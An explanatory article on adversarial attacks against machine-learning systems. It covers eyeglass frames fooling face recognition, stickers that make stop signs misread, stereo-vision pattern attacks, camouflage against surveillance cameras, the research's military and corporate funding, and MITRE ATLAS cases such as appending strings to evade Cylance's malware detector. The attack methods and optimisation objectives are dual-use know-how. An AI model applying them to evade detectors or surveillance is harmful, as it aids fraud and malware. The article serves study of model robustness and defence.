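The calculation compares each pixel with the pixels below and to the right. If a pixel is 0.5 and these neighbours are 0.8 and 0.9, it adds √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 to the total. If the neighbours are also 0.5, it adds nothing. A low total means smooth patches of colour, which a camera captures better than fine speckles and which look more like a real design.

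The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer cannot make. A pixel's score is the product of the distances between its colour and each colour in a list of printable ones. With three printable colours at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the score is 0.04. At distances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, it is 0.24, and an exact match gives zero. To make the list, the researchers printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the results to 30 representative colours. They also corrected for slight differences between the colours requested and the colours printed.

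Three of the researchers then wore the frames in front of two networks, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the network's confidence passed a threshold, as an access-control system might require.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Person impersonated | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
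| 10 people | B | 97.22% | Wearer C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Wearer C was the only one of the three who wore glasses in the smaller network's training photographs. The standard frames never fooled that network when he wore them, so the researchers gave him larger ones covering 10% of the image. They suspected that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

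The impersonation results are stronger evidence than the dodging results. The comparison photographs showed the wearers without frames, so they don't show how often ordinary patterned glasses would have confused the networks. When Sharif and colleagues digitally added randomly coloured frames to images and tested them on Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, several images dodged recognition immediately. Random colours are much less likely to make a system mistake the wearer for one particular person.

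They also tried impersonation on Face++, which returned the three most likely names with confidence scores. Their program kept 25 candidate patterns and moved them towards the ones that had scored best. If the chosen person was not among the three names, it first aimed for someone else, then for the chosen person. All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. But the service had learned only ten faces, and the researchers added the frames to image files instead of wearing them.

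The physical tests took place in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance, with the wearers keeping a neutral expression. The researchers considered this realistic for a door inside a building but not for a street camera. They did not ask other people whether the frames looked suspicious. In a later paper, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), Sharif and colleagues claim to have made frames that are more robust and less conspicuous. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes other attackers who projected patterns of light onto faces instead of using accessories, and tested this on 50 people against two open-source systems and one commercial one.

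### Does a moving camera spoil the attack?

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that physical attacks would be harmless because a car sees a sign from constantly changing distances and angles. They tested YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a picture.

They altered photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The one-step attack could change pixels by up to 51 brightness levels, far more than Kurakin and colleagues had allowed. The table gives two of their results as the share of signs that YOLO found.

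| Attack | 0.5 m, unaltered | 0.5 m, altered | 1.5 m, unaltered | 1.5 m, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps, made on YOLO | 65% | 29% | 28% | 27% |
| One step, made on a sign classifier | 67% | 47% | 30% | 7% |

In the first row, the attack has almost no effect at the greater distance. The attack in the second row works better at that distance. Close up, YOLO found about 70% as many altered signs as unaltered ones, but from further away it found less than a quarter as many. Lu and colleagues explained that patterns made on the classifier were coarser and therefore easier to see from a distance. Distance therefore does not always protect the detector, though each pattern seems to work best within a limited range. YOLO was also bad at finding the small unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so the first attack could not reduce detection much further.

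Lu and colleagues then fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. During one drive, it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it correctly in the rest. They argued that a car could correct such mistakes with a majority vote over recent frames.

The weakness of this argument is that the researchers made each perturbation for a single fixed picture. They acknowledged that much of their attack on YOLO also went into changing outputs unrelated to the stop sign. The paper therefore left open whether someone could design one pattern that works at many distances and angles.

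Researchers at OpenAI soon made a picture of a cat that fooled a classifier at several sizes, and then one that worked at several sizes and orientations. The second picture had obvious signs of tampering. Both were still printed pictures, and the attacker was free to alter the background.

### Stickers for many views

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, took the same approach to real road signs. They photographed stop signs from different distances and angles and in different light, and made further versions by cropping, brightening or distorting the photographs. Their attack looks for one perturbation, δ, that works across the whole collection:

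minimise λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*)

Here xᵢ is one view of the sign, f is the classifier, y* is the label the attacker wants and J is the training error for that label. The mask M is 1 where the stickers may go and 0 elsewhere, so the background stays unchanged. Tᵢ moves, rotates and resizes the pattern to fit the sign in view i. NPS is the printability term that Sharif and colleagues used, and λ controls how strongly the attack penalises large changes.

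Averaging the error over views heavily penalizes patterns that fail completely in some of them. Suppose one pattern gives the wanted label a probability of 95% up close but only 5% from far away. Its average error, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability, is 1.52. A pattern that reaches 60% at both distances has an average error of 0.51, so the attack selects it, even though the first pattern does better up close.

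To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first let the attack change the whole sign under an L1 penalty, which concentrates the changes in a few places. They then placed a mask over the most sensitive areas and computed the pattern again. Some masks were shaped like graffiti, which people might ignore because they are used to seeing vandalised signs.

The researchers trained two sign classifiers. One recognised 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. The other, trained on German signs with American stop signs replacing the German ones, was 95.7% accurate. The lab tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by tests, a phone on a car recorded the approach from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and they classified every tenth frame.

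| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Wanted label | Lab | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size printed poster with faint changes | American | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | Speed Limit 45 | 66.67% | not tested |
| Black and white stickers | American | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German and American | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

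All these attacks were white-box and targeted. Some successes were narrow. From five feet away at 45 degrees, the American classifier gave the stickered sign a 37% probability of being Speed Limit 45 and a 31% probability of being a stop sign. But it misclassified the sign in 84.8% of the sampled frames, so a majority vote over the whole approach to the sign would also have given the wrong answer.

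The stickers address Bishop's second doubt by using conspicuous changes instead of faint ones. The classifiers used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and the patterns were coarse enough to still work at that resolution. A low-resolution camera may help the attacker, since a few large patches then make up more of the classifier's input. The drawback is that anyone can see the stickers, although a driver would still recognise the stop sign.

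The method also worked on everyday objects. One sticker made Inception v3 label a microwave a phone in 90% of test positions. A sticker on a coffee mug made the model label the mug a cash machine in 71.4% of positions and mislabel it in all of them. According to Communications of the ACM, the stop-sign attack and others like it encouraged DARPA, the US military's research agency, to start a programme on defences.

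### Finding a sign before reading it

In the main tests, Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign from each photograph by hand before classifying it, whereas a car has to find the sign first. Lu, Sibai and colleagues focused on this difference in their second reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, in October 2017. They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos of the altered signs. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones.

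Unlike a classifier, a detector must draw a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object before labelling it. Researchers score a box's accuracy by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. If a sign is 100 pixels wide and high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to one side, the shared area is 8,000 pixels and the total area is 12,000. The score is 0.67, which passes a common threshold of 0.5. An adversarial pattern may therefore have to work when it is shifted from its expected position by a fifth of the sign's width.

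Careful cropping removes this uncertainty. Resizing every crop to the same dimensions also removes much of the effect of distance and some of the effect of angle. Lu and colleagues therefore argued that the drive-by results showed less about moving cameras than they seemed to. They added that a detector processes the sign's surroundings, which may help it recognise the sign.

Eykholt and colleagues partly answered the cropping objection by testing the black and white stickers with random crops that included most or all of the sign. Imprecise cropping made it harder to produce the intended label, which appeared in an average of 70% of cases on the American classifier and 60% on the other. It did little to prevent errors, since the two classifiers still gave a wrong label of some kind in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

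The detector test was also limited. Lu and colleagues tested whether the stickers, designed for two particular classifiers, transferred to different networks with a different task. Failure to transfer does not show that a detector can resist a pattern made for it. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown such a pattern.

Within two months, Eykholt and colleagues extended their method to YOLO and reported successful attacks that needed no cropping. In December 2017 the Illinois group published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* and claimed to have produced the first such examples. The dispute ended with both groups agreeing that an attacker can fool a detector, though the attack has to cope with more variation than an attack on a classifier.

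Neither group tested a complete driving system, which has to find and read a sign, combine the results from many frames, and decide whether to brake. The car in the Illinois experiment carried a detector but did not act on its output, and the car in the sticker experiment carried only a phone. The experiments show that parts of a vision system can fail, but they do not measure how often a real car would drive past a stop sign.

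### Patches, clothing and solid objects

In 2017 Brown and colleagues designed a patch that, unlike a sticker made for one sign, is not limited to one object. According to *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024), the patch makes a classifier return a chosen label wherever it appears in the picture and whatever else the picture shows. An attacker can therefore print it without knowing the scene in advance. The 2024 paper suggests changing the design of traffic signs to make patches less effective.

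Athalye and colleagues extended optimisation over many views to three dimensions and printed solid adversarial objects. Eykholt and colleagues point out that these were small replicas and that the search used only simulated changes of view, which can miss some physical effects. Stickers are more practical because an attacker can add them to a full-size object already in place.

Patches can also hide people from detection software. The World Economic Forum's *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (2019) describes a printed picture from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, that a person hangs around the neck. Such a picture is conspicuous to everyone nearby, so Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese Academy of Military Science and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, made a T-shirt that looks plain black until small heating units reveal the pattern.

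### Misjudged distances and patterned cars

Recent work has moved beyond labels to how a vehicle judges distance. In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* reported an attack on stereo vision, which uses two cameras side by side. The software matches each point in one picture with the same point in the other and measures how far it has shifted. The distance is

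focal length × gap between the cameras ÷ shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 centimetres apart, a shift of 12 pixels means the object is 10 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every four pixels, the software can easily match a stripe in one image with the neighbouring stripe in the other. It would then measure a shift of 16 or 8 pixels and place the object at 7.5 or 15 metres.

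The Florida researchers, led by Sara Rampazzi, worked with two Japanese universities and found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system misjudged part of it as close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. An ordinary striped fence can cause similar mistakes without an attacker.

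This is much closer to a test of driving than classifying cropped signs is, but the university gives no success rate and names no commercial car. The team used simulations and a real vehicle at its own controlled test site. It also developed two defences. One changes conventional software so that it recognises repeated patterns and avoids choosing a wrong match, and the other modifies AI models so that they respond differently to such patterns. Training a network on more examples may not remove the weakness, because it lies partly in the geometry of matching two pictures.

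The evidence on surveillance cameras from outside the laboratory consists mainly of demonstrations. Bill Swearingen, a security specialist in Kansas City, spent a year developing noRecognition, a project that generates patterns for clothing and cars. He began by attacking individual open-source detectors and later trained a model to create and improve the patterns. TechSpot reports his own count of about 31 million tests. The software may not mark a person or car with the pattern as a person or vehicle, but someone watching the footage would still see them.

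Swearingen brought a Toyota Yaris covered in one of the patterns to Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas. The car fooled surveillance cameras in a demonstration there, according to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*. Flock's cameras, the project's best-known target, read number plates on American roads. But Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, describes significant gaps between simulated and real-world results. The 31 million tests indicate how widely Swearingen searched, but they don't measure how often a patterned car would escape detection on a street.

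A reporter for 404 Media had a similar experience with a shirt that another designer, Weckert, made after police installed AI cameras outside a Berlin subway station. When the reporter held up the shirt, the box marked "PERSON" disappeared from the screen, and it returned when the reporter lowered the shirt. This is convincing evidence that the pattern affected the software in that demonstration, but a person walking past a police camera cannot watch the screen and adjust the shirt until the box disappears.

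## Who paid for the research, and why

Researchers usually thank their sponsors in a short note at the end of a paper. The table shows whom they thanked in ten of the papers discussed so far and in an eleventh, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). That paper was the first to report that defensive distillation had failed. It described a simpler attack than the one now named after Carlini and Wagner, which they published shortly afterwards.

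| Paper | Year | Sponsors named |
|---|---|---|
| First adversarial examples for deep networks | 2013 | None (researchers at Google, New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook) |
| Fast gradient sign method | 2014 | None (researchers at Google) |
| Saliency-map attack | 2015 | Army Research Laboratory |
| Defensive distillation | 2015 | Army Research Laboratory |
| Black-box attack on online services | 2016 | Google PhD Fellowship in Security; Army Research Laboratory; Army Research Office |
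| Printed and photographed images | 2016 | None (researchers at Google and OpenAI) |
| First report that distillation had failed | 2016 | None (researchers at Berkeley) |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 2016 | Intel, through the ISTC for Secure Computing; Qualcomm; Cisco; AFOSR, under a MURI award; Hewlett Foundation, through the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity |
| Stickers on road signs | 2017 | National Science Foundation (NSF), five grants; Berkeley Deep Drive; Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity; FORCES, which receives support from the NSF; Hewlett Foundation; MacArthur Foundation; a UM-SJTU grant; UW Tech Policy Lab |
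| Altered speech recordings | 2018 | NSF; Qualcomm; Hewlett Foundation, through the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity |
| Review of nine defences | 2018 | NSF; Qualcomm; Hewlett Foundation, through the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity |

The paper on the Carlini–Wagner attack had military, company and foundation funding. Its acknowledgement lists the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), Intel, the Hewlett Foundation, Qualcomm and Cisco. The AFOSR money came through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a Defense Department programme for university teams. Intel's came through the Intel Science and Technology Center (ISTC), a research centre the company financed at Berkeley.

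"None" means that a paper names no sponsor, though someone may still have paid for the work. Google employed the researchers behind the fast gradient sign method, and they thank the developers of DistBelief, the company's software for training large networks. Carlini and Wagner name no sponsor in their short report, but they listed five in a longer paper on the same problem soon afterwards. The acknowledgements give no amounts, so they don't show which sponsor paid most.

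### The Army and data from other people's sensors

The Army Research Laboratory took part in the research as well as paying for it. One of its scientists, Ananthram Swami, co-wrote all three papers that it sponsored. It funded all three through one cooperative agreement on cyber security. The US government uses cooperative agreements instead of grants when an agency expects to be closely involved in the work.

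In 2016 Swami told Popular Science that the Army was interested because it draws on data from many places, including public sensors installed by universities and open-source projects, and doesn't necessarily control all of it. "It's probably fairly easy for an adversary to fool us," he said. He also mentioned the Army's interest in autonomous robots, tanks and other vehicles. The Army hoped the research would give it a head start in protecting such systems before it used them in the field.

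Swami gave much the same reason in a later interview for *Cracking the Code on Adversarial Machine Learning*, from AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and electronics. He said that battlefield networks collect data from many sources, and that the Army doesn't know how far to trust the training data or its labels. In many situations it also has very little training data.

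The problem Swami described includes two dangers. Someone who controls data that the Army later trains on can poison the model, and someone who controls a sensor can feed altered images to a model that is already trained. The three papers study only the second danger.

By the time of the AFCEA interview, the laboratory was looking for general defences. His colleague Brian Jalaian said that earlier defences had each responded to one kind of attack. Defensive distillation, for example, had failed because its designers had tested it against one attack. Jalaian said that researchers now wanted mathematical guarantees against whole classes of attack, ideally from defences that needed no information about the attack. He also wondered whether the weakness came from defining learning as minimising a measure of error, and whether a different measure would make networks more robust.

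Sponsoring this research doesn't mean that the Army was building anything. A spokesperson told Popular Science that research usually takes more than ten years to reach soldiers. By that estimate, any technology based on the 2015 and 2016 papers would be reaching them about now.

### The Air Force and DARPA

The Air Force's aims are less clear. The acknowledgement gives the award number but not the award's purpose, and no Air Force scientist is among the authors.

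DARPA became a funder later, with a programme on defences called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The attack on road signs helped to prompt the programme, which began at the start of 2019, according to Communications of the ACM. This is the clearest case in this history of findings leading to funding. DARPA has since started a successor programme, SABER.

In his master's thesis, *Negative, suppression is VOID*, US Marine Corps major Brian Strom (2021) mentions a partnership between DARPA, Intel and Georgia Tech to develop secure AI. He complains that DARPA concentrates on breakthroughs and gives too little thought to how they will change combat.

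### Google and other companies

Google supported the research by employing some of the researchers and giving Nicolas Papernot, then a doctoral student at Penn State, a fellowship in security. By 2019 Papernot was working at Google Brain, the company's AI research group, so the fellowship may also have helped the company recruit staff.

Neither of the first two Google papers gives a business reason for the work, but both report that training on adversarial examples reduced errors on ordinary images. That is useful to a company even if no one attacks its networks. Goodfellow told Popular Science that a network trained to handle very strange examples might learn the underlying concepts better.

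The same article says that the Google team discovered the effect two years before publishing it, and that they waited because they wanted to be sure it was real. On this account, they did not delay out of fear of helping attackers.

Intel and Qualcomm make chips, and Cisco makes network equipment. All three had an obvious interest in computer security, but the acknowledgements don't include their reasons for funding this work. Berkeley Deep Drive supported the experiments with stickers on stop signs, and its connection to the work is easier to see because it is an industry-backed centre for research on self-driving cars.

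### Foundations and OpenAI

The Hewlett Foundation appears in four of the eleven papers, more often than any other sponsor. For three of them, its money came through Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and the fourth credits both the foundation and the centre. The foundation may have left the choice of projects to the centre, so these credits are weak evidence that the foundation itself wanted research on adversarial examples.

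In *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), OpenAI, then a nonprofit, explained its interest in the subject. It called adversarial examples a concrete problem in AI safety that researchers could work on in the short term, and one hard enough to need a serious effort. Its long-term worry was how to ensure that agents much more intelligent than people behave as their designers intend. Adversarial examples showed that even simple systems could already behave in ways that nobody intended.

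OpenAI's choice of research reflected this aim. Its researchers, working with others from Berkeley and Penn State, attacked agents that had learned to play video games by trial and error. Changes too small for a person to see could make an agent playing Pong move its paddle down when it should go up, or make one playing Seaquest miss enemies. Because these agents choose actions instead of labels, they are closer than a digit classifier to the systems OpenAI worried about.

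Recruitment gave OpenAI another reason to publicise the subject. The article ends by inviting readers who want to work on adversarial examples to apply for a job.

### Did the sponsors influence the results?

A funding acknowledgement shows that a sponsor paid, but showing that the sponsor influenced the research would require evidence that the researchers changed their topic or conclusions because of the money.

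The armed forces probably did not order this research from the start, because they made the awards before anyone had published adversarial examples for deep networks. US defence award numbers include the fiscal year, which is 2012 for the Air Force award and 2013 for both Army awards. Fiscal year 2013 ended in September, and Szegedy and colleagues posted the first paper on these examples that December. But a sponsor can also steer a project after it begins, and the Army laboratory had a scientist on the team.

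The topics fit the sponsors' interests. The Army-sponsored papers begin with what an attacker wants and knows, while the early Google papers begin with how networks learn. OpenAI studied agents, and a centre for self-driving cars supported work on road signs. However, researchers look for sponsors who share their interests, so the same pattern would appear even if no sponsor asked for anything.

There is less sign of influence on the conclusions. Several results were awkward for the organisations that paid for them:

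- Google's own staff showed that Google's image classifiers made absurd mistakes.
- A student on a Google fellowship helped to fool a Google service, with a co-author who worked at Google at the time.
- The Army-sponsored team found a way around its own Army-sponsored defence, by attacking a substitute network.

These examples show that the sponsors didn't prevent unwelcome results from being published. The sponsors may still have influenced the research, since a company can benefit from finding its own faults before others do.

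Carlini and Wagner kept the same subject while their sponsors changed, so their findings can be roughly compared across sponsors. They named no sponsors in their first report on distillation and five in the longer paper. The Air Force, Intel and Cisco are missing from the 2018 acknowledgements. Throughout, they found that attacks worked better, or defences worse, than earlier tests had suggested. The comparison is limited because Qualcomm and the Hewlett Foundation supported three of these papers and may have contributed to the first.

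The researchers' stake in their own methods may matter more than the sponsors' interests. In February 2017 OpenAI wrote that "only two methods have provided a significant defense", and one was defensive distillation. Seven months earlier, Carlini and Wagner had reported that a distilled network was no more secure than an ordinary one. Papernot, who had designed distillation, was one of the six writers of the OpenAI article. The article also says that attackers with more computing power could easily break both methods, and that both worked partly by hiding gradients. Even so, it describes distillation more favorably than the evidence justified, and neither the Army nor OpenAI had an obvious reason to want that.

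Papers with different sponsors also made exaggerated claims, such as the Army-sponsored saliency-map paper's claim about human perception and the first Google paper's description of its transfer results.

### CleverHans and other attack code

CleverHans is a free software library for attacking and defending machine-learning models. Goodfellow and Papernot developed it, and the first version came out in 2016. It is named after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An investigation found that the horse stopped tapping when the people around him reacted to the right number. A classifier can also give correct answers for the wrong reasons.

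OpenAI recommended the library to people who wanted to try breaking their own models. It also contains code for adversarial training, which defenders can use. Shared code makes tests easier to compare. If every team writes its own version of an attack, a programming mistake can make a weak defence look strong.

Carlini and Wagner published the code for their distilled network and their attack, and wrote that anyone could use it to reproduce all their data. They made a few small changes to the saliency-map attack, including the division by temperature that also made the L-BFGS attack work again. The modified attack fooled distilled networks 96.4% of the time, changing an average of 36 pixels. It fooled an ordinary network slightly less often, 86% of the time, but they had tuned it for distilled networks.

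An Army-sponsored researcher, Papernot, helped the Air Force-sponsored team of Carlini and Wagner test and break distillation, a defence he had helped design. Distillation's designers told the team which of the network's outputs the original attack had used, and the later Carlini–Wagner paper thanks Papernot for discussing how the team had rebuilt the defence.

Only four of the nine defences in the 2018 review had complete source code available when it was published. The reviewers argued that releasing the code with a trained model is perhaps the best way to make a claim testable.

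Most of the researchers in the table attacked networks on their own computers, so they had no company to warn. Papernot and colleagues fooled three companies' services with their black-box attack, and they told the companies even though the attack had done no damage.

### Is it safe to publish attacks?

Security researchers often tell a company about a flaw and give it time to write a fix before they publish. This works badly here because there was no complete fix. Alex Kantchelian, a researcher at Berkeley, told Popular Science that attackers are always ahead in computer security, and that it would be dangerous to say retraining had solved the problem. A published attack may therefore keep working for years, and a library such as CleverHans lets people use it without understanding the mathematics.

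One argument for publishing is that hiding research papers wouldn't remove the models' errors, and anyone with ordinary training software could still compute the gradients needed to find them. OpenAI similarly pointed out that hiding a model's gradients doesn't remove its errors.

Publication also corrected false confidence in defenses. Without Carlini and Wagner's report, a company might have trusted the published figure of 0.45% and used defensive distillation to protect a real product. They advised designers to work out why an attack fails and to look for an argument that nobody could adapt it, rather than rely on the failure alone.

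The case for publishing the methods in these papers seems stronger than the case against. Spammers had been evading filters for years before the first paper appeared, and a defender can't measure a network's weakness without attacking it. Publishing ready-made examples that fool a particular product in use could be harder to justify, because they would save an attacker work and teach other researchers little.

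### Deceiving an enemy's machines

The worry about weapons is that an army can use the same methods to fool an enemy's systems. The Army scientists describe their aims as defensive, and AFCEA quotes Swami as saying the Army wants its systems to be robust enough to deter manipulation. But Freedberg, a reporter for Breaking Defense, quotes Brian Sadler, another senior scientist at the laboratory, describing the problem from the attacker's side: "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system." Sadler was explaining how an adversary could find a model's blind spots, but the same knowledge would help the US Army attack someone else's model.

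Strom argues openly for this use. Modern infantry tactics depend on suppression, which means firing at enemy soldiers so they take cover while other troops move. An autonomous weapon feels no fear, so gunfire affects it only by damaging it. Strom concludes that troops will need ways to deceive such machines, and that the United States should invest in military uses of attacks on machine learning. With help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, he compared adversarial examples with data poisoning, using simple classifiers and simulated data.

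Strom wrote his thesis as a student, partly because he thought the Defense Department was investing too little in deception, so it does not represent military policy. It is evidence that an officer saw a use for published research, but not that the original sponsors had one in mind. The T-shirt with a hidden heat-activated pattern, which the Chinese Academy of Military Science helped make in 2025, shows similar interest in China. Its designers also published their work.

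Some researchers may object to any military use, whatever the sponsor's stated aim. Strom recounts that Google later withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone video with computer vision, after employees protested. The black-box paper had linked Google and the Army on a smaller scale, with a Google employee and an Army scientist among its authors. Its results were available to everyone, including the Army's potential adversaries.

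## What attackers can do with these weaknesses

The attacks in the earlier sections need very different kinds of access, which limits the ones a real attacker can use. The table compares the seven groups of experiments. The voice attacks and the physical attacks each have two rows because their two versions worked very differently.

| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker could change | Visibility | Wrong answer | Success rate | Setting |
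|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS, 2013 | White-box | Every pixel of a file | Invisible on photographs | Chosen | Every image tried | Researchers' own computers |
| Fast gradient sign, 2014 | White-box | Every pixel of a file | Visible on digits | Any | 89.4% of digits | Researchers' own computers |
| Saliency map, 2015 | White-box | Up to 112 pixels of a file | Scattered bright dots | Chosen | 97.1% | Researchers' own computers |
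| Substitute model, 2016 | Black-box | Every pixel of a file | Visible | Any | 84.2% on MetaMind | Online service, trained on the researchers' data |
| Carlini–Wagner against distillation, 2016 | White-box | Every pixel of a file | Faint on photographs | Chosen | 100% | Researchers' own computers |
| Hidden voice commands, 2016 | Black-box | The whole sound | Obvious noise | Chosen | 60% | Phones in a conference room |
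| Altered speech, 2018 | White-box | Every sample of a recording | Quiet, but no listening test | Chosen | 100% | Audio files only |
| Eyeglass frames, 2016 | White-box | The frames | Conspicuous | Chosen | 16% to 100% | Indoors, at a fixed distance |
| Stickers on a stop sign, 2017 | White-box | Parts of the sign | Conspicuous | Chosen | 85% of video frames | Drive-by, with signs cropped by hand |

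The success rates are not directly comparable because the researchers used different targets and allowed different amounts of change. But the attacks that never failed all needed the model's weights and control over every number in the input file. Every attack that worked through a camera or a microphone made a change that anyone nearby could notice.

### What each kind of access is worth

A spam filter or malware detector usually has only two labels, so any mistake it makes about a malicious file is to label it harmless, which is what the attacker wants. An untargeted black-box attack is therefore enough. Biggio and colleagues needed just 100 labelled files to train a useful substitute for a PDF malware detector. The attacker also writes the whole message or program, and can change as much of it as they like if it still delivers the advertisement or infects the computer.

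Face recognition is harder to exploit for someone who wants to open a door than for someone who only wants to avoid being recognized. To open the door, the attacker needs the system to return one particular name, while any wrong name is enough to avoid recognition. The eyeglass frames hid their wearers more reliably than they made a network identify the wearer as a chosen person.

A voice command has to be exact, and its value to an attacker depends on what the assistant can do. An attacker gains nothing by waking a phone, but might gain something by making the assistant text a premium-rate number or unlock a door.

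In a vehicle, almost any error could be harmful, because a car that misclassifies a stop sign may not stop. But the attacker cannot edit the camera's picture, one misclassified frame is unlikely to matter, and none of these experiments tested a complete driving system.

Most of the attacks in the table need the model's weights. An attacker has them if the developer has published the model, and can sometimes do nearly as well with a substitute model. An attacker may also be able to steal the model. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an exercise in which Microsoft's testers entered the company's network with a valid account and copied a model and its training data. They made adversarial examples offline, then used them successfully against the live service. However, someone already inside a company's network probably has easier ways to do damage.

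### Documented attacks and frauds

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, labels each case in the catalogue as an incident or an exercise. The table lists eight cases, including crimes and tests by researchers.

| Target | Attacker | Method | Gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance malware detector, 2019 | Security researchers | Added harmless-looking text to malware | No |
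| ProofPoint email filter, 2019 | Security researchers | Trained a substitute on leaked scores and looked for influential words | Not mentioned |
| Face identification service, 2020 | MITRE's own testers | Printed a patch designed on a substitute | Very likely |
| Kaspersky malware detector, 2021 | Kaspersky's own researchers | Altered malware to fool a substitute | Yes |
| Chinese tax system, from 2018 | Two fraudsters | Showed the face check an animated photograph | No |
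| California unemployment benefits, 2020–2021 | One fraudster | Wore wigs and forged driving licences | No |
| Phishing detector, 2022 | Unknown criminals | Altered company logos by hand | No sign of them |
| Customer checks at financial companies, 2024 | Sellers of a tool called ProKYC | Generated identity documents and selfie videos | Not mentioned |

Two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, found a very simple way to bypass Cylance's malware detector. They studied Cylance's public talks and patents, then turned on detailed logging in the product to work out which properties of a file made it look safe. The product also had a second model, which could overrule the first by judging a file harmless. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes them as saying that the detector relied heavily on strings of text and had a strong bias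 towards one game.

Researchers added selected strings to the end of malicious files, and Cylance's detector classified most of them as harmless. The method worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a warning from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, puts the reported success rate at about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. Even at 50%, an attacker whose file was detected could try another. The warning says that unsophisticated attackers could use the method because they would not have to rewrite their malware, but it does not say that any had done so.

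This is essentially the good-word attack that Lowd and Meek had used on spam filters, applied to a neural network in a commercial product. Cylance released a patch within three days of learning about the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the specific strings but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave attackers enough room to tamper.

The researchers who attacked ProofPoint's email filter also looked for good words. They noticed that the filter left its scores in the headers of the emails it processed, so they sent many emails through it and trained a neural network to predict the scores. According to MITRE, "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" made an email look safer, while "software", "99" and "unsub" made it look more suspicious. The researchers used this knowledge to write emails that got past the real filter.

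Kaspersky's test is the clearest use of gradients against a commercial product. The product extracts a file's features on the customer's computer and sends them to a model on the company's servers. The researchers could take apart the local software to learn which features mattered, but treated the model as a black box. They used the product to label a collection of files, trained a substitute model on those labels, and used the substitute's gradients to change malware without breaking it. Most of the altered files got past the real detector. Biggio and colleagues had used much the same method in 2013.

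MITRE's testers similarly trained a substitute model on public data, designed a pattern that would still work when seen from different views, and printed it. The pattern made a commercial face identification service return a wrong identity that the testers had chosen. Optimising such a pattern normally means following the substitute model's gradients.

The two face frauds were much more profitable and needed no knowledge of the model. In the Chinese case, the fraudsters bought personal details and high-definition photographs of faces on a black market. They animated the photographs to make the faces blink, and used modified phones with a virtual camera app to pass the video off as live. Once inside the tax system, they sent invoices from a fake company. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023) reports that the fraudsters collected $77 million.

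A man in California made fake driving licences with stolen personal details and photographs of himself in wigs. He then wore the matching wig in the selfie that ID.me, an identity-checking company, compared with each licence. He filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefits and received at least $3.4 million. In 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

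AVID classifies the Chinese fraud as an adversarial example, and a fact sheet from MITRE (2023) calls it "an adversarial attack". Neither fraud fits the narrower meaning of an adversarial example, which is an input that the model gets wrong and a person gets right. The face comparison was correct both times, since the video did show the victim's face and the man in the selfie was the man on the licence. The systems failed because one accepted video from a false camera and the other accepted a forged document. A network immune to every attack in the earlier sections would have made the same decision.

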